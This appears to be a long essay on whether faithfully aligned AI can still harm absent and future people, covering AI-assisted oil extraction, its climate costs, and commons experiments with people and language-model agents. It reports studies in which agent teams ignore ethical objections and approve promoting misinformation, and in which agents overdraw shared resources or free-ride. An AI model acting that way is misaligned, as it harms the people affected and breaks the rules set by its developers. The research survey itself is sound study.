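*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of *Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that such outcomes are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent. If aligned AI would decide better, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. How much this would help future people depends on whom the AI is aligned with. An AI that ran a city's water supply for its present customers would waste less and repair leaks sooner, but if those customers wanted cheap water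 now, it would still drain the aquifer.

The same essay discusses whether society could deal with the problems as they appear. That is a reasonable hope for harms that living people notice, such as falling wages, but not for slow, permanent ones.

Other critics expect AI systems to be so obedient that developers can easily stop them from lying or tampering with measurements. People would then notice that they were losing influence and could react. Some add that people would keep an income if they all owned shares and the state taxed AI. Both replies partly address the risk to people alive today. But shares bought today belong to their buyers, not to future people, and an accurate measurement of falling groundwater helps only if someone with power cares about the result.

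A commenter on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* called the loss of influence a problem but not an existential threat by itself. In his view, humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if one billionaire took over the earth, killed almost everyone else and lived a very rich life served by obedient AI. Another commenter found this disgusting. Under the first commenter's definition, a perfectly obedient system could kill almost everyone without causing an existential catastrophe.

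*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the gradual accounts as a group, including Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and points out that they all assume, explicitly or not, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption matters a great deal for predictions about who will run the economy, but less for the harms that faithful systems do to absent parties, because the farmers' irrigation software could use up the groundwater without getting any better.

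### Whether alignment adds up

Großmann makes the general point that "alignment does not compose." He argues that if aligning each AI system is supposed to make it safe to use, it has to stay safe when it interacts with other aligned systems. If someone also has to align the group, aligning its members was not enough. The same problem arises when the group interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives, so alignment has to be established again at every level.

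Großmann cites experiments in which groups of AI agents behaved worse than their members' training would suggest. He admits that these studies define alignment in different ways and that none of them shows the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The example of the 100 firms avoids that problem by assuming perfect alignment. When the loss falls on the firms, every owner ends up 20 worse off even though every AI serves its owner perfectly.

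When the loss falls on absent parties, however, AI systems that are each aligned with their own owner are also aligned with the owners as a group. Each AI earns 10 for its owner, and together they earn 1,000 for the group. Nothing goes wrong among the AI systems or between them and their owners. Learning to align groups of AI systems with groups of owners would therefore solve the firms' problem but would not help the absent parties.

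Großmann responds to Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology whose effects always pass through people and institutions. He agrees that they do, but argues that institutions also adapt to new abilities and incentives, which can create new dangers. In the production web, for instance, countries loosen their rules to attract automated firms. The normal-technology view is most reassuring where institutions already protect the people at risk, but they protect future people rather poorly.

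Krakovna and colleagues propose designing AI systems that avoid harmful side effects by preserving the ability to carry out other tasks later. For example, a building robot might avoid concreting over good soil because somebody may want to plant there. Großmann accepts that this can work in controlled settings but thinks it would be much harder in an open society. Such a robot would also be somewhat less obedient, because it would keep saving soil for others when its owner wants a car park.

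Others object that alignment is meant to prevent catastrophes, so blaming it for every lesser harm is unfair. Großmann answers that this objection assumes people can tell beforehand which harms will become catastrophic, even though small changes can combine and cross thresholds that nobody foresaw.

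## AI used to extract more oil and gas

Oil and gas companies already buy AI that helps them get more fuel out of the ground at a lower cost. Customers burn the fuel, and the carbon dioxide does damage long after the producer has spent the money from selling it. Sterman and Turliuk (2026) warn in *The Net Climate Impact of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that warming from AI's emissions will last for decades to millennia, even if AI later helps to cut emissions by the same amount.

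### What the systems do

Companies survey for oil by sending sound waves into the rock and recording the echoes. Computers turn the echoes into a picture, which specialists search for places that might hold oil. The Boston Consulting Group claims that AI can cut the processing of a three-dimensional survey from a year to about two weeks, according to Inside Climate News' *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*. ExxonMobil, the largest American oil producer, uses AI on its surveys off Guyana. The software takes a few days to produce a ranked list of unusual features for a person to check, an Exxon vice president said in BOE Report's *Exxon using AI for faster analysis of Guyana’s oil fields* (2026). He added that new technology has let Exxon return to prospects elsewhere that it once considered uneconomic.

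Equinor, a Norwegian energy company, reprocessed its survey data from the Norwegian continental shelf and credits the sharper images with 27 discoveries. The Lens' *AI was supposed to cut emissions* (2026) reports that an executive called AI "key" to the discoveries, though Equinor also used new seismic technology.

Oilfield-service companies such as SLB and Halliburton also sell AI that guides the drill and helps decide where to place wells. Exxon has two automated rigs in the Permian Basin, the biggest American oilfield, in Texas and New Mexico. Robotic arms on these rigs lift and connect the pipes, and one rig drilled two miles horizontally in just over six days, the third-fastest time in Exxon's history. But Reuters' *Exxon turns to automated drilling in the Permian* (2026) describes people directing the robots from screens, so the rigs are weak evidence of what AI in particular can do.

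Once a well is producing, sensors measure its temperature, pressure and flow, and software helps engineers decide which wells to adjust or repair. Bahrain's state energy company is working with SLB and an AI start-up, Geminus, on a system that recalculates the best settings for its wells and pipelines in real time instead of over several hours. A Geminus manager told Semafor that extra oil from existing equipment is the cheapest a company will ever produce (*Bahrain bets on AI to boost oil output*).

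The research firm Rystad Energy expects AI mostly to bring average wells closer to the best ones, because the best American shale wells are already near their physical limits. It estimates that American onshore wells could improve by nearly 10 per cent on average, according to Origo's *Végül az olajipar lehet, ami oltárt emelhet a mesterséges intelligenciának* (2026).

### Deals and output claims

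In February 2019, ExxonMobil announced that its subsidiary XTO Energy would use Microsoft's cloud computing and machine learning across 1.6 million acres of the Permian Basin. Exxon expected the project to generate billions of dollars over ten years and to raise output by as much as 50,000 oil-equivalent barrels a day by 2025. The software would help the company decide how to drill and complete wells and where to send its staff.

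It isn't clear whether Exxon ever got those barrels. Seven years later, Microsoft did not confirm to DeSmog, whose reporting The Lens carried, that the partnership still exists, and the references to it on Exxon's website still lead to the 2019 announcement. Exxon's total output doesn't settle the question, because much of the later growth might have happened without the deal. Its Permian production had already risen by 93 per cent in the year before the deal, according to AOG Digital's *Exxon, Microsoft Ink Cloud Computing Deal for U.S. Shale*.

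More recent deals are larger. In August 2026 ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, and SLB agreed to use AI across 120 rigs (The National, *Adnoc and SLB to use AI to cut workload across 120 rigs*, 2026). ADNOC wants to produce five million barrels a day by 2027. Exxon plans to increase its Permian output by almost 40 per cent, to 2.5 million barrels a day, by 2030. Shale producers typically recover about 10 per cent of the oil in the rock, and Exxon hopes to double the share it recovers by the early 2030s with more than 40 technologies.

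Companies do not always use efficiency gains to produce more oil. Chevron claims to have made its drilling and fracking in the Permian more than 30 per cent more efficient, yet it plans to hold output there steady at about a million barrels a day and keep the extra cash.

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell the technology or want to impress investors with it. *Counting own goals* (Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra, 2026) reviewed the industry's literature on digital tools and found many promised gains but few explanations of how the tools would achieve them. It also cites a review by petroleum specialists, which concluded that few of the tools had matured in twenty years.

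### The "enabled emissions" criticism

Holly Alpine led sustainability programmes at Microsoft, and her husband Will built AI platforms there. In 2021 they sent the company's leaders an eight-page memo about its work for oil producers. Both later left, and Holly wrote in Fortune (2024) that she could no longer reconcile Microsoft's public stance on the environment with its help for the oil and gas industry. They founded a campaign about "enabled emissions", their term for the extra emissions that occur because AI makes fossil fuels cheaper to produce. Technology companies generally leave these emissions out of their own carbon accounts.

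In August 2026 the Alpines and two co-authors, Nathan Geldner and Maksym Chepeliev, published a study in the journal *npj Climate Action*. They put forecasts of AI's productivity gains in fossil fuels and renewable energy into a model of the world economy. In the model, annual emissions rose by 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 1.2 to 4.8 per cent of energy-related emissions in 2024. Holly Alpine told Axios that, across 64 scenarios, emissions fell only when AI did not raise fossil fuel productivity (*AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, 2026). To keep emissions flat, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as it improved oil and gas.

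The upper estimate is equivalent to burning an extra 11.5 million barrels of oil a day, about 230 times the gain Exxon hoped for in 2019. Gains on that scale are possible if the whole industry adopts AI, but no company has documented anything close to them. The model's estimates may be too high because it leaves out AI's potential to speed up inventions such as fusion power. They may also be too low because it omits methane, a much stronger greenhouse gas than carbon dioxide that leaks from wells and pipes, according to *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*. The range is best read as a rough guide to how much AI could affect emissions if the industry's own forecasts are right.

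*Microsoft won't save the planet*, by reddmonitor, recounts how Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended working with oil companies. He argued that the world cannot stop producing oil tomorrow and that higher productivity will help the companies move to clean energy. In reply to the 2026 study, a Microsoft spokesperson told Inside Climate News that progress had to balance "today's energy needs with the innovation required for tomorrow". The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, disputed that producing more energy conflicts with lowering emissions.

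Nadella's defence depends on what producers do with the extra money. Exxon's plan for the Permian suggests that they will spend much of it on producing more oil.

Another defence is that refusing the work would achieve nothing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute thinks other suppliers would inevitably step in if the big cloud companies withdrew. Google's experience partly supports this. In 2020 it promised to stop building custom AI tools for extraction, as Keating reported in *Google backs off on custom AI for oil and gas extraction*, but producers still have plenty of other suppliers, and Google remains the industry's third-largest cloud provider. The presence of other willing suppliers may excuse a company that does the work, in the way that Bob's competitors partly excused him, but people born later suffer the same warming whoever supplied the software.

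Microsoft's shareholders have twice voted on whether the company should report on the risks of this work. The second proposal came from the Alpines, and As You Sow publicised it in *Microsoft AGM* (2025). It won 8.75 per cent of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on AI and Machine Learning Tools for Oil and Gas Development*. PRI gives 9.71 per cent for the first. Both proposals asked about risks to Microsoft, since even people who object on behalf of the climate have to explain to shareholders how the shareholders themselves might lose.

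### What 50,000 barrels a day would cost

Burning a barrel of oil releases about 0.43 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the worldwide harm from a tonne emitted in 2020 at $190, its central estimate. If Exxon did gain 50,000 barrels a day, or about 18 million a year, the cost would be

50,000 × 365 × 0.43 tonnes ≈ 7.8 million tonnes a year

7.8 million tonnes × $190 ≈ $1.5 billion a year

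The climate damage comes to about $82 a barrel. Exxon's break-even price in the Permian is below $30, so if it also had to pay for that damage, it would need to sell its oil for up to about $112 a barrel.

The number of barrels is the weakest part of the calculation, since Exxon hoped for at most 50,000 a day. Roussilhe and colleagues assume that wells stand idle 15 per cent of the time, which lowers the total to 6.7 million tonnes and the cost to about $1.3 billion. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021) gives Greenpeace's estimate for the same contract as 3.4 million tonnes, which would lower the cost to about $650 million.

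The 0.43-tonne figure could be too high, because Exxon counted "oil-equivalent" barrels, which can include natural gas, and gas releases only about 0.31 tonnes for the same energy. If a third of the extra output were gas, the cost would fall to about $1.35 billion. The figure could also be too low, because shale oil takes more energy to extract than conventional oil, as Roussilhe and colleagues point out, and leaking methane would add to the harm.

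The EPA's figure of $190 a tonne depends heavily on its discount rate, which starts at 2 per cent a year. Starting at 2.5 per cent gives $120 a tonne, and Exxon's extra barrels would cost about $940 million a year. Starting at 1.5 per cent gives $340 a tonne, and they would cost about $2.7 billion a year.

The size of this effect suggests that much of the cost falls on people not yet born. If all the damage happened this year, the discount rate wouldn't matter. A single loss would have to fall about 106 years from now for its present value to grow from $120 to $340 when the rate drops from 2.5 to 1.5 per cent, because (1.025 ÷ 1.015)¹⁰⁶ is about 2.8. This is only a rough average, since the real damage is spread over centuries and the EPA's rates change over time.

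Some of Exxon's extra oil would also replace oil from other producers. When Exxon sells more, the price drops slightly, so buyers use more oil and other producers pump less. Suppose that for each dollar the price falls, buyers use *d* more barrels and other producers pump *s* fewer. The share of Exxon's extra oil that adds to world consumption is *d* ÷ (*d* + *s*). That share is half if *d* and *s* are equal, and a quarter if *s* is three times *d*. These values are illustrative, and the table assumes that the displaced oil would have been as dirty as Exxon's.

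| Starting discount rate | Harm per tonne | Nothing displaced | Half displaced | Three-quarters displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $940 million | $470 million | $240 million |
| 2% | $190 | $1.5 billion | $750 million | $370 million |
| 1.5% | $340 | $2.7 billion | $1.3 billion | $670 million |

A reasonable estimate is therefore several hundred million dollars a year, if the barrels exist at all.

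The effect on emissions also depends on whether the software increases the total amount of oil recovered from a field or only extracts the same oil sooner. If it only speeds up extraction, the field will produce less later, and the drop in emissions then will offset most of the earlier increase. Exxon's plan to double the share of oil it recovers is more worrying, because the additional oil would otherwise have stayed in the rock.

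### The emissions AI could avoid

AI can also reduce emissions, possibly by far more than one oil contract adds. In *AI and climate change*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, estimates that existing AI applications could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035. That is about 180 times the 7.8 million tonnes from Exxon's hoped-for gain, and three times the emissions from all data centres in the IEA's fastest-growth scenario. The estimate leaves out any scientific breakthroughs. Most of the savings would come from ordinary improvements, such as better control of heating and cooling, which can save around 10 per cent of the energy a building uses for them, and better routes and driving, which can make vehicles 5 to 10 per cent more efficient.

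Researchers at the London School of Economics and the consultancy Systemiq are more optimistic. They estimate that by 2035 AI could avoid 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of emissions a year in power, transport and food.

The IEA's figure assumes wide adoption of these applications, and the agency sees no current momentum that would ensure it. Many organisations lack the data, equipment or skills, and regulations hinder others. Cheaper travel might also lead people to travel more, for instance by taking a self-driving car instead of the bus. The IEA warns that the total effect in 2035 could be marginal. In its 2026 update, the agency says AI could save about 3 per cent of the world's final energy use by 2035, again if deployment scales up, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

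Roussilhe and colleagues criticize the IEA for giving extra oil and gas production only a brief section and leaving the resulting emissions out of its calculation. The criticism is fair, since the IEA itself estimates that AI could increase technically recoverable reserves by 5 per cent, as Greenberg reports in *AI Net Climate Impact Could Be More Negative Than We Thought*.

The IEA's savings are a poor defence of the oil contracts even if they all materialise, because a landlord can install better heating controls whether or not Exxon finds more oil. Leak detection is a better defence, since the same contracts often include it. Exxon expected its Microsoft system to help it find and repair methane leaks faster. Like the cheap filter in the example of the automated firms, this costs the owner little, and Exxon can sell the gas it saves. Two academics interviewed for *Expert Assessment* (2025),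 a report on AI's environmental risks, acknowledged this benefit but thought the industry mainly used AI to extract more oil and gas, and to do it faster.

### How much of the harm comes from AI

Exxon's software is faithful by the test applied to Mark's recommendation model. Exxon announced beforehand that it wanted more oil, and the emissions come from burning that oil. If the software never helped produce the extra oil, it disappointed Exxon but did less harm. Making the software more accurate or better at following instructions would not help future people, because it would then probably find more oil.

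AI's share of the damage is small, though. The 7.8 million tonnes is about 0.02 per cent of the world's 2024 emissions from burning fuel. Even at the top of the Alpines' range, AI would add less than 5 per cent to energy-related emissions.

The industry was also using computers long before the current excitement about AI. Roussilhe and colleagues estimate that its yearly spending on digital goods and services rose from about 20 billion in 2000 to 48 billion in 2022, when it was about four times what renewable and nuclear energy companies spent. One of the first uses of CUDA, the software that opened Nvidia's graphics chips to general computing in 2006, was processing geological surveys for oil companies. Roussilhe and colleagues note that the spending figures do not prove that computers increased production. If computers did increase it, AI is continuing an old trend. Producers and their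 customers were already leaving most of the climate damage to other people long before they used computers.

AI may increase the amount of oil worth extracting. Future people cannot pay a producer to leave oil in the ground, but some has stayed there because it was too hard to find or too expensive to pump. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the cost of drilling new American wells by about 30 per cent and increase the country's recoverable oil by 8 to 20 per cent, according to the IET, a British engineering institution. If that happened, future people would lose some of the protection that high costs have unintentionally given them.

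## Experiments with shared resources

In an experiment, researchers can choose who bears a loss and compare what happens. They have no such comparison for Exxon, so they cannot tell from its production figures whether the company would pump less oil if its own shareholders bore the climate damage.

### People who inherit a pool

In *Cooperating with the future*, a 2014 paper in *Nature*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues put players into groups of five, called generations. The first group shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each group there was an 80 per cent chance of another, so a game would last five groups on average.

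A group that emptied the pool earned 100 units, while one that stopped at the limit earned 50. Emptying the pool would cause the later groups, four on average, to lose 50 units each, or 200 in all. These absent parties had no way to respond.

When each person decided alone, 68 per cent of players were considerate, taking no more than 10 units, their fair share of the limit. Yet of the 18 pools due to pass to a second group, only 4 survived the first. Two reached a third group and none reached a fourth. In most groups a minority of players did the damage. If four people take 10 units each and a fifth takes 20, they remove 60, which is enough to destroy the pool. If each player has a 68 per cent chance of being considerate, the chance that all five are is 0.68⁵, or about 15 per cent, which is not far from the 22 per cent of pools (4 in 18) that survived.

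Hauser and colleagues then tried a vote on another 20 pools. Each player proposed an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived until the games ended.

Under this rule a pool needs only three considerate players out of five. If *p* is the chance that a player is considerate, the chance of getting at least three is

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

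If 68 per cent of players are considerate, the formula gives a survival rate of about 81 per cent, so the voting rule alone would have saved most pools. Voting also raised the share of considerate players to 88 per cent, probably because nobody had to fear that others would take more. At that share, the formula gives about 99 per cent.

Voting reliably preserved the pool only when it bound every player. In a further version of the experiment, three players followed the median of their own votes while the other two took what they liked. In a simulation of 10,000 pools based on players' actual choices, 84 per cent survived 15 generations under full voting and 1.5 per cent under partial voting. Partial voting looks better over a single generation, but the risk accumulates because every generation faces it and none can undo the loss. A pool with a 76 per cent chance of surviving each generation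 has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of surviving 15.

Voting worked because most players already cared about the next group. A selfish majority would have voted to empty the pool, and the rule would then have forced the considerate minority to do the same. When the researchers lowered the limit from 50 units to 40 or 30, players had to give up more, and each cut of 10 units reduced a pool's chance of surviving by about 15 percentage points.

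If each of these players had sent a faithful AI to play in their place, the AIs would have taken what the players wanted to take and exhausted the same pools. AIs that could commit their owners to a joint limit might have saved the pools, as the vote did. This limits what the example of the 100 automated firms shows, because the owners of those firms cared only about profit. If most owners care somewhat about future people but don't trust each other, better cooperation between owners does protect future people.

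The game is much simpler than a real aquifer or climate. Players knew exactly where the limit was, and the later groups were strangers who lost a payment rather than their water supply. Hauser and colleagues also found that more democratic countries tend to have more sustainable energy policies. The pattern held after they controlled for income, inequality and corruption, but a correlation across 128 countries is weak evidence that voting is the cause.

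The same basic failure has occurred in other laboratories. In *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, Lohse and Waichman (2020) had groups pay for something that would benefit only later groups. Without punishment, the groups seldom raised enough. Letting members punish others in their own generation helped, but only partly.

In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) gave some players a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool they left behind. Those players left more, as one would expect from the forest owner who plans to sell. The effect disappeared when the researchers also played recordings of people chatting. They suspect that the noise made the group seem larger, and so made each player's own chance of benefiting seem smaller. Similarly, an experiment by Sherstyuk and colleagues,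 described in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, found that lasting harms were harder to control when new people kept replacing the decision-makers than when the same ones stayed on.

### A fishery run by language models

In most experiments with AI agents, the agents that cause the loss also bear it. The best known is GovSim, which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced to test language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Five copies of a model play fishermen who share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, see what everyone caught, and talk. If at least 5 tons of fish remain, the stock then doubles, up to the lake's limit. If less remains, the stock collapses.

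The five can safely catch 10 tons each. If they catch 12 each, 40 tons remain and grow back to 80. The next catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, and in the third month there aren't enough fish for each to catch 12 tons. Two other settings use the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds decide how many sheep to put on a shared pasture. In the other, each pallet of goods a factory makes pollutes 1 per cent of a shared river.

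Over a twelve-month run, five agents that respect the limit get 120 tons each, while five that empty the lake in the first month get 20. Even a selfish agent that can plan ahead therefore gains from restraint. In Hauser's game, by contrast, restraint halved a group's earnings, however well its members planned.

Most models failed anyway, and eight of the thirteen in the main results never kept the resource going for the full year. The best, GPT-4o, did so in 53.3 per cent of its runs, and Claude 3 Opus in 46.7 per cent. These scores are out of date, since developers have replaced all of those models with far more capable ones.

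The most likely explanation is incompetence. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without discussing it with a group, even the best chose a sustainable amount no more than 30 per cent of the time. Scores on this test accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in how long each model's resource lasted. General ability could explain both results, but either way the models that failed were mostly bad at the job and would have poorly served a principal who wanted fish.

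The researchers also tried a prompt based on an old question in moral philosophy, "What if everybody did that?" It made the resource last four months longer on average. However, the prompt also included a specific limit and a warning that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than that. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from giving the agents the limit, which they were bad at calculating.

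The question also protects absent parties less than it seems to. In Hauser's game, if everybody in the first group takes 20 units, they all do very well. The question counts against taking 20 only if "everybody" includes earlier groups, because then the players would have inherited an empty pool. Samoylenko's *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* sets up a similar test for agents that share computers. An agent considers what would happen if "relevant others" followed the same rule, so whether the test protects future people depends on who counts as relevant.

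One version of GovSim more closely resembles a faithful agent with a selfish owner. After three months, a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare joined four GPT-4o agents. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent. In one run that went well, the newcomer made a huge first catch, the others objected, and it took less from then on. It isn't clear whether the newcomer had stopped following its instructions or had worked out that preserving the fish stock was more profitable.

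Either way, the others were present and could object. In a separate test, agents that could not talk to each other overused the resource by 22 per cent more than agents that could. People born later cannot talk to those using a resource today, and unlike the agents, they cannot take a share of it now either.

### Newer models

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 on a shared reserve of electricity. In each run, four copies of one model played small producers with spare power by day and a shortage at night. Each agent had instructions to keep its own supply running. It could charge a private battery, add power to the shared reserve, draw on that reserve or cut its own use. The agents could not communicate or see what the others took.

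The reserve regrew like a fish stock. With *S* units, a capacity of *K* and a growth rate of *r*, it gained about *rS*(1 − *S*/*K*) each round, a gain that is largest when the reserve is half full. The researchers varied the growth rate so that the agents' combined demand was below, equal to or above this maximum.

All three models overdrew the reserve when demand exceeded the maximum, but not otherwise. When demand was 20 per cent above the maximum, the agents' early requests averaged 21 per cent above it, so they made hardly any allowance for the shortage. Within five to seven rounds, the reserve had fallen below the level at which it regrew fastest. The agents then had to rely more on backup power, and the reserve lost capacity.

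The researchers calculated that selfish agents would have kept the reserve going if they valued each round's electricity at 95 per cent of the previous round's, a discount rate of about 5 per cent a round. The models' behaviour looked more like that of agents with a much higher discount rate.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues call this an alignment failure of the whole system. Each agent also failed at its assigned job, because it had instructions to keep its supply running and helped to cut it off. Two of the three models are small, cheap versions, and stronger ones might plan better. That would help the four producers but not a fifth who arrived after they had gone, because good planning for the four might include emptying the reserve on the last day.

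More capable models do not always cooperate more. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) describes a game in which seven agents received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a common fund. Models that reason at length before answering became free-riders, keeping their tokens while others contributed. The prompts deliberately suggested no goal, so the results do not show whether free-riding agents served their principals well or badly.

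*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. Agents that shared a network, or ran rival firms in a market, tended to cooperate when their instructions referred to more than one round and did not present the game as zero-sum. Much of their written reasoning was about fairness. But fairness among the agents does not protect people outside the game. When rival firms cooperate in a market like this one, they usually produce less and charge their customers more.

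### Sharing computers

AI agents already share one resource in practice, which is computing power. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) models a race for it in which five agents draw on a system with a capacity of 20. If their requests add up to more than that, an agent that asks for *x* receives

*x* × (20 ÷ total requests)²

If all five agents ask for 8, the total is 40 and each gets 2. If they all ask for 4, each gets 4. But if one asks for 8 while the others ask for 4, the same formula gives it about 5.6 and each of the others 2.8. So every agent has a reason to ask for too much, even one that serves its owner perfectly.

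In the 2026 poster *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, first authors Angelo Huang and Van Truong, with Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, build a research programme on this kind of case. The poster argues that agents which are each aligned can still produce unsafe results when they share a finite resource, so designers should give groups of agents rules and sanctions, much as human communities have done. It classifies such rules but reports no experiment, and it assumes without testing that the agents are faithful.

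The victims in these cases are present. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, that agents from different organisations can fail together in ways that no single organisation's controls can address. Those organisations can at least agree on shared rules.

Computing power is also a poor stand-in for groundwater, because an overloaded server recovers once the agents ask for less, and unused computing time can't be saved for future people. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues mention public databases and open-source code, which are better stand-ins. Agents that fill a database with errors to finish their own tasks sooner harm the people who use it later.

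### Teams that serve the client better

Few of these games give the agents a clear employer. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a clear employer in twelve tasks and compared single agents with teams built from the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they mainly tested.

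In ten tasks, the agents advised a business, such as a regional bank that wanted higher profits. In the other two, they wrote software. One program had to recommend the news articles that would attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tended to get more views. The other selected which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as sending them home.

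With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on the business goals but worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, the researchers measured ethics by how well a proposal followed Anthropic's published rules for the model. They checked the automated scores against human ratings of 74 proposals, which averaged 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22 per cent of the gap.

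The teams went wrong partly because they divided the work. A manager split up the task, and an agent responsible only for financial projections did not consider who might get hurt. When other agents raised concerns, their colleagues ignored them and then stopped emailing them. In one software run, an agent that had written a more balanced program approved a colleague's plan to promote as much misinformation as possible.

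By the standards of a client who wanted only profit, the teams were more faithful than a single agent, but by Anthropic's standards they were misaligned because they broke its rules. In the sepsis task, the teams were instructed to keep both costs and missed cases low, so a team that saved money by missing cases followed only half of its instructions. Some of the failures also look like ordinary incompetence, since the teams lost information that one of their members already had.

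Großmann cites the study to support his view that alignment does not compose, but the effect varies a lot between models. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consulting tasks and almost vanished in the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. The researchers found no consistent gap in OpenAI's models. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team, and teams of GPT-5-mini had trouble sending emails in the right format.

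The people at risk in these tasks, such as borrowers and patients, are alive. Each consulting task is also based on conduct that an American regulator had formally called unlawful. The bank task, for instance, resembles the case of Countrywide Financial, which reached a $335 million settlement over discriminatory loans. The study therefore cannot show how agents treat a harm that no law forbids, such as Bob's coolant. If teams lose track of harms that regulators already punish, they may well lose track of a gas that does its damage in 300 years, though nobody has tested this.

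### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to give an AI agent a principal's goal whose pursuit harms later generations. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) comes close in one respect, since it has ten generations of agents. They play a game in which they donate to each other, the richer half survive, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before they start. But the generations don't share a pool of resources that earlier agents could deplete.

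Hauser's game could fill the gap with a few changes. To exclude competition at first, one agent would have the whole pool of 100 units to itself and would act for one human owner, who would receive money for every unit it took. The pool would refill if the agent took 50 or fewer, and there would again be an 80 per cent chance of another round. The same owner would return for the next round in half of the games, and a new person would take over in the other half. That person should be real, as in *Neural mechanisms underlying interindividual differences in intergenerational sustainable behavior*, where the next generation consisted of participants who came in about a week later.

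An owner who keeps coming back earns 250 units on average if the agent always takes 50, and 100 if it empties the pool at once. An owner who plays a single round earns 50 if the agent takes 50, and 100 if it empties the pool. Emptying the pool therefore serves a selfish owner well only when that owner plays a single round.

Before the game, the researchers would privately ask each owner how much they would take themselves, knowing what it would do to the next person. They would also check that the agent could predict what each choice would leave behind. The agent would then get an ordinary instruction, such as to earn as much as possible. For owners who had privately chosen to take everything in a single round, the results could be read like this:

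| Same owner returns | New owner takes over | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent empties the pool | Agent empties the pool | It plans badly |
| Agent holds back | Agent empties the pool | It serves a selfish owner faithfully |
| Agent holds back | Agent holds back | It gives the next owner more weight than its own owner does |

An agent in the bottom row is misaligned with its owner, though later owners would welcome this. It may be following its developer's rules. Other owners would privately have chosen to leave half, as most of Hauser's players did. An agent that emptied the pool for one of them would have failed her, even if it followed her instruction exactly.

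A second version could bring back five agents, each with a different owner. If single agents left enough for the next owner but groups of five did not, competition would be the likely cause, and a binding vote among the owners might solve the problem. If single agents also emptied the pool, a vote would help only where most owners had wanted to leave something.

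## An AI aligned with everyone now alive

An AI that faithfully served every living person might still drain an aquifer that people will need in 2150. Having AI serve humanity as a whole instead of one owner or firm would settle many of the cases so far. The shareholder in the poisoned town, for instance, would count as a resident too. But a vote among all eight billion people alive would protect future people only if most voters cared about them, just as a vote saved Hauser's pools only because most players cared about the next group.

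Korinek and Balwit's social alignment would presumably count people born later too. But votes, surveys and markets can only show what people now alive want. This matters most when the living could gain a great deal from a gamble that might end humanity. Two recent papers model the development of advanced AI as such a gamble.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Jones (2023), an economist at Stanford, asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year, five times the usual American rate, but that each year of using it carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the 1 per cent figure. In his model, a planner chooses how many years to run the AI to maximise expected welfare.

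Let *g* be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk, and *v* the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ*v* is less than *g*, so the planner stops when *v* reaches *g*/δ, which is 10 here. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and average consumption at about $40,000, so *v* starts at about 6. It then rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money.

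How fast *v* rises depends on the curvature of utility, which economists write as γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare, and consumption has to grow 55-fold before *v* reaches 10. That takes 40 years, over which the planner accepts a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, there is a limit to how much consumption can raise welfare. The planner stops after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 per cent, and accepts a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, *g*/δ is 5, and the planner never starts, whether γ is 1 or 2.

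Jones then considers a risk that people face only once, when they adopt the AI. With γ at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, total welfare is

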